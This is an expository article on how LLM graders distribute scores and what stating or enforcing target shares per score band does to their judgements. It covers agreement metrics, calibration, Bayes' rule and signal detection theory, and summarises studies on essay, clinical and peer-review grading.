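# Target score distributions for LLM graders: what happens when a fixed share must fall in each band

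## Score bands, target distributions and how agreement is measured

An LLM grader is a large language model prompted to score work such as chatbot answers, essays or case summaries. Researchers also call it an LLM judge, or LLM-as-a-judge. People use LLM graders because expert marking is slow and expensive. A band is one score or a range of scores on the grading scale, such as 9 to 10, and a target distribution sets the share of the work that should fall in each band.

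Operators usually decide to set a target distribution after getting disappointing scores. For example, an operator asks a model to rate 200 chatbot answers from 1 to 10, and nearly every answer gets an 8 or a 9. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10 and rejected answers scored only slightly lower. Such scores barely separate good answers from passable ones, so the operator adds "about 10% should score 9 or 10" to the prompt. The effect of this instruction depends on how the grader works and on what the operator means by "should".

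A grading prompt normally contains a task, a scale, an output format and often a rubric, meaning written criteria for each level of quality. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Their prompts cast the model as an experienced examiner and asked for a mark out of 100. Some versions included the university's full rubric, some gave one line per grade band, and some had no rubric. Each call to the model contained a single assignment, an approach called single-item grading. The model carries no memory from one call to the next, so its marks cannot depend on how many top marks it has already given.

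In batch grading, several items share one prompt. A template in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) lists numbered student answers with instructions to grade each one independently and reply with one line per item, but the model can still compare the answers.

### Information, instruction and quota

The operator's 10% could be given to the grader as information. Corsi and colleagues' prompt for Nottingham included the distribution of marks in a sample of earlier submissions: about 9% Firsts (70 and over), 50% upper seconds (60–69), 38% lower seconds (50–59) and 3% Thirds (40–49). Including these figures doesn't instruct the grader to match them. They might make a grader more reluctant to award a First to a borderline essay. This would raise the cut-off, meaning the strength of evidence at which a grader moves an item into the next band, but three excellent essays in a row could still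 all get Firsts.

The 10% target could also be an instruction, if the prompt tells the model to make its scores fit it. A model given all 200 answers at once could try to do this by counting. A single score has no distribution, so a model that sees only one answer cannot literally follow the instruction and can only become stricter or more lenient.

Both of these can be called "stated shares", since the percentages are in the prompt and nothing enforces them. Real prompts often mix the two. Sanghi (2026), in *Prompt Design for LLM Essay Scoring*, asked models to label parts of school essays Ineffective, Adequate or Effective. One version of the prompt combined information (most parts are Adequate), a rule for deciding (prefer Adequate when in doubt) and advice on particular parts of an argument. If the labels change under a prompt like that, the result doesn't show which sentence caused the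 change.

A quota, by contrast, acts on the final scores. The operator sorts the 200 answers by the grader's raw scores and gives the top 20 a 9 or a 10, whatever their raw scores were. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents one softer version, a scoring tool called Attune. The user picks a target distribution, and an optimiser searches for scores that are close to it and also consistent with the model's comparisons between pairs of items. The result can miss the target if the comparisons conflict with it strongly enough, whereas a strict quota always produces the specified shares.

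A target may not match the base rate, which is the true share of items in a band in the population under review. An operator can base a target on past data, a guess or the result they want. Even past data can mislead. Corsi and colleagues computed their percentages from a fifth of the assignments, which staff had marked in the ordinary way. They warn that these marks may differ from those of the full cohort because students had volunteered the work.

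### Grading against a standard and grading against the other items

A quota also changes what a score means. Under standard-based grading, which education researchers call criterion-referenced assessment, a 9 means that the answer fits the rubric's description of a 9. Any number of answers can earn one, just as any number of people can pass a driving test. A quota makes grading relative, or norm-referenced, so a 9 means that the answer beat most of the others in the batch. Employers grade this way when they force a fixed share of staff into each performance rating. Suppose the operator improves the chatbot and grades a fresh 200 answers. With a 10% quota, exactly 20 of them get a 9 or 10, as before, so the scores don't show the improvement.

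An LLM grader can drift toward relative grading even without a quota. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared model scores for AI-written work with ratings from people experienced in the relevant occupation. When one fine-tuned model scored responses one at a time, differences between tasks' average scores accounted for 37.8% of the variation in its scores. When it scored the responses to a task together, typically five at a time, that share fell to 18.1%, and a response's rank within its set explained about 90% of the rest. Lyu and Thompson also changed the examples and the output format, so seeing the responses side by side may not account for all of the shift. Still, these scores provide little information about whether one set of five is better than another.

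### Ordering and scale placement

Ordering is which items a grader ranks above others, regardless of the scores it gives. Scale placement is where on the scale those scores fall, in both average and spread. Lyu and Thompson illustrate the difference with a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means acceptable. A model rates the same five 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The model ranks the summaries in the same order as the worker, but the worker accepts three and the model accepts none.

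The gap is just as wide among real graders. In the study's data, Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned model put pairs of responses in the workers' order about equally often (59.5% and 59.6% of pairs, with half credit for ties), yet the two models' average scores were 4.4 points apart. The spread of scores matters as well as their average. GPT-OSS-120B came within 0.12 points of the workers' average but accepted 78.4% of responses, while the workers accepted 61.1%, because its scores bunched near the acceptance threshold.

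A prompt's wording may affect where an LLM grader's scores fall on the scale more than how it ranks the answers. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models graded candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems under three different prompts. The scores shifted with the wording, but the rankings under different prompts correlated above 0.9. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because both models come from one family and each score was averaged over 64 calls.

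A made-up example shows that a grader can have one of the two properties without the other. Suppose the target is 10% of items at 9–10, 20% at 7–8, 50% at 4–6 and 20% at 1–3, and experts' scores for ten items fit it exactly. Grader X assigns the experts' ten scores to the items in shuffled order. Grader Y ranks the items in the same order as the experts but scores them too high.

| Item | Experts | Grader X | Grader Y |
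|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| G | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| H | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| I | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| J | 2 | 5 | 6 |

X meets the target exactly but scores the best item below the two worst. Y misses the target badly, with 30% of items at 9–10 and nothing under 6. Its scores show inflation, meaning a higher average than the reference scores (7.8 against 5.0), and compression, meaning a narrower range. Y is still the more useful grader, because relabelling its 10 as 9, its 9s as 7, its 8s as 5, its 7s as 4 and its 6s as 2 recovers the experts' scores exactly. No relabelling of X's scores can do this. An operator who checks only the distribution of scores would pick X.

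### Measures of agreement

Accuracy is the share of items on which grader and human give the same score. X gets 30% by luck and Y gets 0%. Accuracy also overstates the quality of a grader that favours the most common band. About 79% of the essay parts in Sanghi's study are labelled Adequate, so a grader that always answers "Adequate" is right about 79% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing accuracy separately for the items that humans put in each band, then averaging the results. The always-Adequate grader gets 100% on the Adequate items and 0% on each of the other two bands, so its balanced accuracy is 0.333. The difference matters when a prompt states target shares, because pushing a model toward the most common label can raise accuracy without improving its judgement of individual items.

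Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example with 100 items, 10 of which meet a criterion. A grader that finds five of the ten and has no false positives has 95% accuracy and a kappa of 0.64, while one that always answers "no" has 90% accuracy and a kappa of zero.

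Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) extends this to ordered scales by charging for the square of the distance between two scores:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here O is the observed share of items that the grader scored i and the human scored j, E is the share expected by chance if both kept their own score distributions, and K is the number of points on the scale. Mistaking a 9 for a 4 is penalised 25 times as heavily as mistaking it for an 8. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement. X gets −0.05. Y gets 0.38 despite its perfect ordering, because QWK also penalises scores that differ from the human's.

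Corsi and colleagues therefore also report a normalised QWK, which divides QWK by the highest value that the two score distributions allow. Y gets 1 on that measure. For Claude Opus 4.6 at Cambridge, they found a QWK of 0.493 and a normalised QWK of 0.672, which means part of the shortfall came from the spread and level of its marks. So a higher QWK after an operator adds a target does not show that the grader has become better at telling good work from bad.

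Rank correlation compares the order of the scores rather than their values. Spearman's version runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). Y gets 1 and X gets 0. Rank correlation is undefined for a grader that gives everything an 8, because there is no ordering to compare. With only two bands, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out, Spearman's, Pearson's and Kendall's correlations are equal, so reporting all three adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

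Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap in points between the grader's score and the human's. X, the useless grader, has a lower MAE than Y, at 2.4 against 2.8. A grader that gave all ten items a 5 would beat both, at 1.6, because MAE rewards staying near the middle of the scale.

Earth mover's distance compares the two score distributions without matching scores item by item. It is the smallest average change, in points per item, that would turn one distribution into the other. Moving one item in ten from 8 to 9, for example, gives a distance of 0.1. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports it beside MAE because a method can get a low MAE by pulling every score toward the average, and the distance shows the lost spread. The distance can never exceed MAE, because it equals the error that would remain if the same two sets of scores were re-paired to minimize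 error. For Y the two figures are equal, because all its error comes from where its scores fall on the scale. For X the distance is zero, and the whole 2.4 comes from giving scores to the wrong items.

| Measure | Grader X (shuffled) | Grader Y (right order, too high) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 27% | 0% |
| QWK | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0 | 1 |
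| Mean absolute error | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0 | 2.8 |

### Three meanings of "calibration"

The literature on LLM graders uses "calibration" in several easily confused senses. In statistics and machine learning, it commonly means that probabilities match frequencies, so that 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right. Subasic and colleagues use it for a map from a grader's scores to human scores, which they fit on an anchor set, a sample scored by both humans and the grader. Sanghi uses it for a prompt that describes how often each label occurs, and explicitly distinguishes this from the probability sense. Corsi and colleagues use it for both a "calibration intervention", which puts grade percentages in the prompt, and a "linear calibration", which shifts and stretches the marks afterwards.

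It is clearest to use "calibration" for fitting a grader's scores to human scores, "probability calibration" for confidence, and "stated shares" for percentages in a prompt. Calibration requires human scores, and it cannot reverse the order of any two items as long as it never gives the item with the higher raw score a lower final score. Stated shares require no human scores, only a belief about the percentages. Because the model grades the items again with the shares in its prompt, they can make the ordering better or worse.

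## How LLM graders spread their scores when given no target

Without a target, LLM graders rarely reproduce the human score distribution, and they differ from it in different directions. Lyu and Thompson tested 33 grader configurations from six model families on the same AI responses to workplace tasks. Some configurations differed only in the prompt or settings, so the 33 results are not independent. The test set held 4,501 ratings from workers in the United States, on a nine-point scale where 7 or more means acceptable.

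Every configuration ordered responses better than chance. When workers scored two responses to the same task differently, the median configuration agreed with their order 63.1% of the time, counting ties as half, and the best one 65.8%. These results are modest, since a simple regression on word frequencies, trained on 36,649 other worker ratings, reached 64.3%.

The graders disagreed far more about where responses belong on the scale. Workers gave 61.1% of the responses a 7 or higher. Across the graders, that share ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, with a median of 43.9%. The average score was lower than the workers' for 29 of the 33 configurations and higher for the other four. Each response had only one human rating, which limits how well any grader could match individual scores, but random noise in those ratings would not make a grader's average too high or too low.

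| Grader, scoring one response at a time | Average difference from workers (points) | Share scored 7 or higher | Pairs in the workers' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 | 3.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −1.09 | 47.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.12 | 78.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.91 | 97.9% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on worker ratings | +1.21 | 89.8% | 59.6% |

Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly everything an 8. It ranked one response above the other in only 5.1% of the pairs that workers did not tie, so an operator who used its scores to put a fixed share of responses in each band would have to divide the many responses tied at 8 arbitrarily.

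Lyu and Thompson also compared ways of choosing a grader, selecting one on half of the tasks and using it on the other half. Selecting for the smallest average error picked GPT-OSS-120B every time, despite its bunched scores, and missed the acceptable share by 17.3 percentage points. Selecting for the best ordering missed it by 10.5 points on average, and selecting directly on that share missed it by 5.8.

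### Attempts to restore the workers' scale

None of the prompting changes in the audit reliably brought scores back to the workers' scale, and some moved them further away. Adding worked examples with real worker ratings to Qwen3.5-9B's single-item prompt lowered its average from 1.09 points below the workers to 2.01 below, and its acceptable share from 47.6% to 31.5%. Averaging five sampled scores per response barely changed the average, and ensembles of several models still scored more than a point below the workers. A prompt with a rubric, worked examples and several responses at once raised the untuned Qwen model's acceptable share to 52.9%, still eight percentage points below the workers' share.

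Lyu and Thompson used human ratings to correct the graders' average scores. They fitted a rising curve from each grader's scores to worker scores and tested it on tasks left out of the fit. This cut the average error to 0.003 points or less for all 32 configurations with near-complete scores. But the corrected scores clustered around the mean, so the share at 7 or above still differed from the workers' acceptable share by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Directly fitting the probability of a 7 or higher reduced that error to at most 0.1 percentage points.

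A control that used a constant instead of a grader did equally well, because it only had to match the workers' overall share. The corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Combining grader scores with a small sample of human ratings produced estimates that were at best about 4% less variable than estimates from the human sample alone.

Batch grading, which Lyu and Thompson call listwise grading, had mixed effects. The batch prompt for the fine-tuned Qwen model also added a worked example and shortened the output. Switching to this prompt raised the model's correlation with workers on individual responses from 0.214 to 0.263, but lowered its correlation with the workers' average for each task from 0.215 to 0.096 and for each occupation from 0.254 to 0.087. The model's average score fell from 1.21 points above the workers' to 0.65 below.

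The researchers set thresholds for these three changes in correlation in advance, then repeated the comparison on 4,646 ratings from other workers and tasks and found all three again. This fits the model's drift toward relative grading, but the pattern may not be general. The batch prompt improved ordering in all six matched comparisons, but agreement on averages clearly fell only for two versions of the same fine-tuned model.

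### Compression at both ends

Workplace graders were mostly too harsh, but graders can also score weak work too high and strong work too low, which compresses scores from both ends. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave four models 597 drawings from the Clock Drawing Test, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. Patients draw a clock face showing a given time, and the drawing is scored from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The sample had 100 drawings at each human score, except for 97 at 0, and the prompt described all six levels.

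GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as an image model the researchers had trained for the task (91%). But it often scored drawings at the ends of the scale one point closer to the middle. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that humans had scored 5. It did use the top score, giving a 5 to 26 of the drawings that humans had scored 4, but to only 22 of those that humans had scored 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet compressed their scores even more, and GPT-5 showed the same pattern on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

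Some of this pull toward the center is unavoidable, since an error on a 0 can only go up and an error on a 5 can only go down. The trained image model faced the same limits, and 25.6% of its scores erred toward the center, against 34.0% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also made larger errors overall, so the two models differ in degree. Zeros were also rare in the underlying survey (97 in roughly 12,700 test drawings), so an uncertain grader can have good reason to avoid them.

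LLMs show a similar pattern when grading essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), models scoring essays from 0 to 1000 averaged 62 points too high on the weakest fifth and 216 too low on the strongest. Noise in human scores exaggerates such gaps, because some essays land in the top fifth by luck. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM graders' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points for each extra point in the essays' reference scores. Human raters' scores rose by about 0.50, even though they were compared against noisier scores.

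A grader can also spread scores further apart than a human does. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared raw code reconstructed from compiled programs with versions that a language model had cleaned up. The LLM grader's ordering correlated at 0.77 with a human's, but the gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large in the grader's scores as in the human's. The comparison used only one human rater and 20 pairs, so it is only a counterexample. There is also no way to tell whether the grader or the human was closer to the truth.

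### Lenient and harsh reviewers

Peer review gives a starker example of scores that barely vary. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The main sample had 50 clear accepts, 50 borderline papers and 50 clear rejects. Human reviewers gave these groups average scores of 6.8, 5.4 and 3.4. Given the text without figures or author names, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Adding the figures raised Qwen's averages to between 7.5 and 8.1, and Pixtral's to between 7.1 and 7.3.

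Alharbi picked the groups using the human scores, so those scores were bound to separate them. This doesn't explain why the models hardly separated them. Most of the accepted papers were also final versions, revised after review, which if anything should have led the models to score them higher than the rejected papers.

More capable models do better. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) gave 300 papers from the same conference to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third accepted for oral presentation, which is more selective.

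| Reviewer | Median, rejected | Median, poster | Median, oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models separated accepted from rejected papers, but none reliably separated posters from orals, and none gave a 0 or a 10. Gemini gave higher scores than the human reviewers in every group. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave scores close to the humans' for rejects and posters, but scored orals lower.

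*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences between model families when it tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences. Most models scored papers higher than humans did. Llama-3.3-70B was above the human scores by 1.50 points on ICLR 2023, 1.81 on ICLR 2025 and 2.43 on NeurIPS 2022. GPT-5.4 was about half a point below them on both ICLR sets, and GPT-5.4-mini was below them on all three sets.

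Inflation is therefore common, but no single correction can fix it for every grader and dataset. Subtracting 1.5 points would correct Llama's average on ICLR 2023, but it would leave Llama almost a point too high on NeurIPS 2022 and push GPT-5.4 nearly two points below the human reviewers on ICLR 2023. A prompt that tells every grader to be stricter would have the same problem.

LLM graders vary on other tasks too. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five LLM graders with human experts. Four were too lenient, and GPT-5.4 was again the exception. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far chatbots defer to their users, found that the ranking of chatbots was stable across graders, but on one measure GPT-5.4-mini's scores were 6 to 34 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash's.

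A single model may not have a fixed level of strictness either. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that leniency rates on borderline items ranged from 0% to 100% across models in a classification task where overall accuracy was high. GPT-OSS-120B was among the models at 0%, yet in Lyu and Thompson's audit it accepted far more responses than the workers did. The tasks and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that a correction for one task may not work on another.

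### What a change of prompt changes

If strictness depends on the prompt, rewording the prompt is an obvious remedy. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, three prompts produced similar rankings even though one asked for a score from 1 to 10, one for a score from 0 to 7 and one for a verdict on correctness. Lyu and Thompson's data, which don't rely on averaging dozens of calls, also suggest that prompts change the scale more than the ordering. Across six batch prompts for the untuned Qwen model, the share rated acceptable ranged from 36.0% to 52.9%, while the share of pairs in the workers' order stayed between 61.5% and 63.4%. Two equally accurate prompts can still produce different orderings, because they can get different pairs wrong.

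Smaller changes have smaller effects. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), rewording a prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point. For 439 of the 495 items graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rewording did not change whether the score matched the human's. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, a long, detailed prompt cut the leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4% with little change in accuracy.

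However, the order of answers isn't always stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two graders to choose between pairs of answers using two prompts with the same meaning, and repeated each comparison 20 times. The preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases. The sample covers only ten questions, but it suggests that rewording a prompt can reverse close comparisons even if it leaves a long ranking mostly unchanged.

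The range of the scale matters too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on all three. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which penalizes differences in level as well as in order. Agreement between the human and model averages was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

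The advantage of 0–5 is small and did not hold on every task. Changing the scale also changed the scores themselves, even after the researchers converted them to a common range. The average agreement between a model's scores on the three scales was 0.958 for moral choices but only 0.740 for open-ended chatbot answers. An operator who adds a target and changes the scale at the same time therefore cannot attribute the whole result to the target.

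### Why scores bunch together

One explanation is that the grader has nothing to compare an item with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* argues that most responses seem strong in isolation, so models default to generous scores. Tests partly support this. When Lyu and Thompson moved GPT-OSS-120B to a batch prompt with a worked example, the share of worker-separated pairs that it ranked in either order, rather than tying, rose from 53.1% to 85.5%. But the share of items it rated acceptable fell from 78.4% to 33.7%, so it went from too lenient to much too harsh.

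Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5 a set of 30 example drawings, five for each score from 0 to 5. The share of true 5s that it scored correctly rose from 22% to 52%, while the share for true 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. Much of the compression remained even with the examples.

Another possible explanation is training. Developers commonly train models on human preferences between answers, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may absorb people's reluctance to give extreme ratings. They did not test this hypothesis, which would require comparing the same model before and after that stage of training. A simpler version is that training for agreeable answers produces generous graders, but this does not easily explain why Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini scored workplace responses far lower than the workers did.

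Removing medical language from the prompt, to test whether it was making the models cautious, made GPT-5 worse. The share of true 5s it scored correctly fell to 5%. This is evidence against medical caution as the cause, but it leaves the broader training hypothesis open.

The third explanation concerns how a model turns its probabilities into a score. Before printing a score, the model assigns a probability to each possible one. Suppose it gives response A a 30% chance of a 7, 60% of an 8 and 10% of a 9, and gives response B 10%, 50% and 40%. If the model prints the most likely score, both get an 8. A probability-weighted score keeps the difference:

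score = Σ s × p(s)

where s is each possible score and p(s) is its probability. A gets 7.8 and B gets 8.3.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had 12 models score pairs of responses, one response at a time. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in another 42.5%. A ten-point scale cut the ties to 27.1%. In separate benchmarks, probability-weighted scores were at least as accurate as ordinary ten-point scores at picking the preferred response for most models, with gains of up to five percentage points in average accuracy. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that using the whole score distribution usually beat taking a single score.

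Printing one score hides some distinctions, but it cannot be the whole cause of compression. The 12 models' scores bunched near the top even though the researchers sampled them from the models' probabilities instead of always taking the most likely score. Weighting scores by their probabilities also cannot create a wide spread if the model puts nearly all its probability on 8 and 9 for every item. For some models whose score probabilities were a poor guide to quality, the researchers got better results by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity. The internal activity of those models reflected differences in quality that their printed scores did not.

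In other cases the grader seems to miss the difference. Alharbi inserted 145 errors, such as a result in the abstract that contradicted a table, into 55 of the conference papers. The two models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper's claims. A grader that overlooks a flaw has no basis for scoring that paper lower, even if the prompt states what share of papers should fall in each band.

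## What knowing the expected shares should do to a judgement

Knowing what share of papers belongs in each band can change what a grader should conclude about a paper, even though it adds no evidence about that paper. Suppose an essay combines a strong argument with careless referencing, a mix found in some excellent essays and in many merely good ones. The rarer excellent essays are, the more likely it is that this one is merely good. Probability theory gives the exact size of the adjustment an ideal grader would make.

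### Bayes' rule for bands

Bayes' rule combines the base rate of each band with the evidence from the item:

P(band k | evidence) = share(k) × P(evidence | band k) / Σⱼ [share(j) × P(evidence | band j)]

P(evidence | band k) is how often items in band k show evidence like this. The sum runs over all the bands, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

This example assumes that the earlier target matches the true shares, with 10% of answers at 9–10, 20% at 7–8, 50% at 4–6 and 20% at 1–3. A chatbot answer has features that, compared with their frequency among 4–6 answers, are four times as common among 9–10 answers, three times as common among 7–8 answers and a tenth as common among 1–3 answers. A grader that treats all four bands as equally common should give the answer a 49% chance of belonging at 9–10, a 37% chance at 7–8 and a 12% chance at 4–6. With the true shares, those chances become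 26%, 39% and 33%, so the most likely band changes from 9–10 to 7–8.

### The cut-off moves and discrimination stays the same

Signal detection theory shows the effect most clearly when there are only two bands. Researchers developed the theory in the 1950s to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, but DeCarlo's *On Some Applications of Signal Detection Theory in Psychology and Education* also lists essay grading in large-scale tests among its uses. In the standard version, set out in Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, each item gives the observer a single number x, the strength of the evidence that it belongs in the top band. The evidence is noisy, so x varies even among items of the same quality. For both ordinary and top items, x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 0 for ordinary items and d′ ("d-prime") for top items. So d′ measures how well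 the evidence distinguishes top items from ordinary ones.

The grader awards the top band whenever x exceeds a cut-off c. To make as few errors as possible, it should do so when the top band is more likely than not. By Bayes' rule, that happens when the evidence favours the top band by more than the ratio of ordinary to top items. At strength x, the evidence favours the top band by a factor of exp(d′x − d′²/2), and solving for x gives the cut-off:

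c = d′/2 + ln(share of ordinary items / share of top items) / d′

With equal shares the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies midway between the two means. As top items get rarer, it rises.

The shares have no effect on d′. Of two items, the one with the higher x is more likely to be a top item whatever the base rate, so an ideal grader's ordering doesn't change. If a real grader orders items better after an operator adds shares to the prompt, the improvement can't come from Bayes' rule. The extra text may have changed how the model reads the items.

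People can move a cut-off without losing discrimination. *Treatments of bias in detection and recognition models* (Dusoir, 1975) describes an experiment in which four experienced observers tried to keep their rate of false detections within set ranges. They learned their actual rate after every block of 50 trials, and their averages came within 0.04 of the targets with no drop in discrimination (d′). Without such feedback, people do less well. Landy reports that when signals become rare or common, observers typically move the cut-off in the right direction but not far enough. Language models also miss the ideal shift, but in different ways, which experiments with stated shares have measured.

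### A top band of 10%

Suppose 10% of items belong in the top band and a grader has a d′ of 1. Given one top item and one ordinary item, the grader would rank the top one higher 76% of the time. No grader in the workplace audit did that well, although many of the pairs there may have been closer in quality.

The formula gives a cut-off of 0.5 + ln 9, or about 2.70. Few items reach it.

| Rule | Cut-off | Items awarded the top band | Top items found | Errors, as a share of all items |
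|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the two bands as equally common | 0.50 | 34.7% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| Award the top band to exactly 10% | 1.44 | 10.0% | 32.9% | 13.4% |
| Make as few errors as possible | 2.70 | 0.8% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| Never award the top band | none | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |

An ideal grader that learns the true share therefore gives the top band to under 1% of items. It does barely better than a grader that never awards the top band, because evidence this weak rarely outweighs odds of nine to one against that band.

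To give 10% of items a top score, the grader has to lower its cut-off to about 1.44. An item at that cut-off has only a 22% chance of actually being a top item. So "use the true shares as evidence" and "reproduce the true shares" are different instructions, and an operator who writes "about 10% should score 9 or 10" could mean either. If the operator thinks too few items get top marks, telling the grader to use the shares as evidence can make the problem worse, even though the 10% is correct.

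The second instruction is also harder to follow. A grader can minimise errors using only the probability that the current item belongs in the top band. To award the top band to exactly 10% of items, it needs information about how strong the evidence will be across all the items, because the cut-off of 1.44 depends on d′. The observers in Dusoir's review had feedback to guide them, but a model that scores one item per call does not.

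A third possibility is that the grader could assign the top band at random, giving it 22% of the time to an item with a 22% chance of being a top item. This matters because language models often produce their scores by random sampling. Over many items, this would reproduce the 10% share on average, but it would find only 19% of the top items and make errors on about 16% of all items, more than a fixed cut-off at 1.44 would. Adjusting the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, is not a clean way to move a cut-off either, since *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that temperature changed both the cut-off and the discrimination of the models it tested.

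The conflict fades as discrimination improves. When d′ is 3, the error-minimising grader awards the top band to 8.9% of items and errs on 3.4%, while awarding it to exactly 10% raises errors only to 3.5%. *OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that forces a classifier's labels into given shares, and states a theorem that these labels minimise errors if the shares are true and the probabilities accurate. The 10% example meets both conditions, yet the forced labels differ from the error-minimising ones. The theorem holds only if the error-minimising labels already occur in the true shares, which is nearly the case when d′ is 3 but far from it when d′ is 1.

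With more than two bands, each boundary has its own cut-off, and the most common band gains items that would otherwise go to its neighbours. For example, the shares might again be 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%, with the average strength of evidence rising by one standard deviation from each band to the next one up. The error-minimising grader then puts 7% of items at 9–10, 11% at 7–8, 71% at 4–6 and 11% at 1–3. It is right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a grader that puts everything at 4–6.

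### A grader that already expects certain shares

These calculations assume a grader with no prior expectations about scores, but a language model probably has some. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B to count the letters in sequences whose lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 100. The model was accurate when the answer was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, and scored 0% on most other lengths. Grading is a different task from counting letters, but a grader could similarly favour an 8 before reading the answer.

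If the grader's existing expectation is known, there is a simple correction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, multiply each band's probability by its new share over its old share, then rescale the results to add up to 1:

corrected P(k) = P(k) × new(k)/old(k) / Σⱼ [P(j) × new(j)/old(j)]

Suppose a grader gives an item an 80% chance of being in the top band, based on an expected top-band share of 50%, but the true share is 10%. Multiplying each band's probability by its true share divided by its expected share gives 0.8 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16 for the top band and 0.2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36 for the other. The corrected chance is 0.16/0.52, or 31%.

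Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. Correcting with the true shares raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% when one class made up only 10% of the test items, and made no difference when the classes were still equal. The correction is valid only if the share of items in each band has changed but the items within each band look the same as before. An operator who switches from short factual questions to long essays changes the items within each band too, so the correction no longer applies.

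For a language model, the bigger obstacle is knowing the old share. Shin and colleagues point out that the distribution behind a pretrained model's predictions is typically unknown. If the grader's 80% already accounts for only 10% of items being top items, then 80% is right, and "correcting" it to 31% counts their rarity twice. In the two-band example, double counting raises the cut-off from 2.70 to 4.89, so the grader would award the top band to about five items in a million.

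A stated share in a prompt carries the same risk. The operator can't see whether the model uses the stated share instead of its own expectation or on top of it. The model may also give the stated share the wrong weight. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) told models how common AI-written texts were. Models without assistant training shifted their judgements too little, and most of those with it shifted too far.

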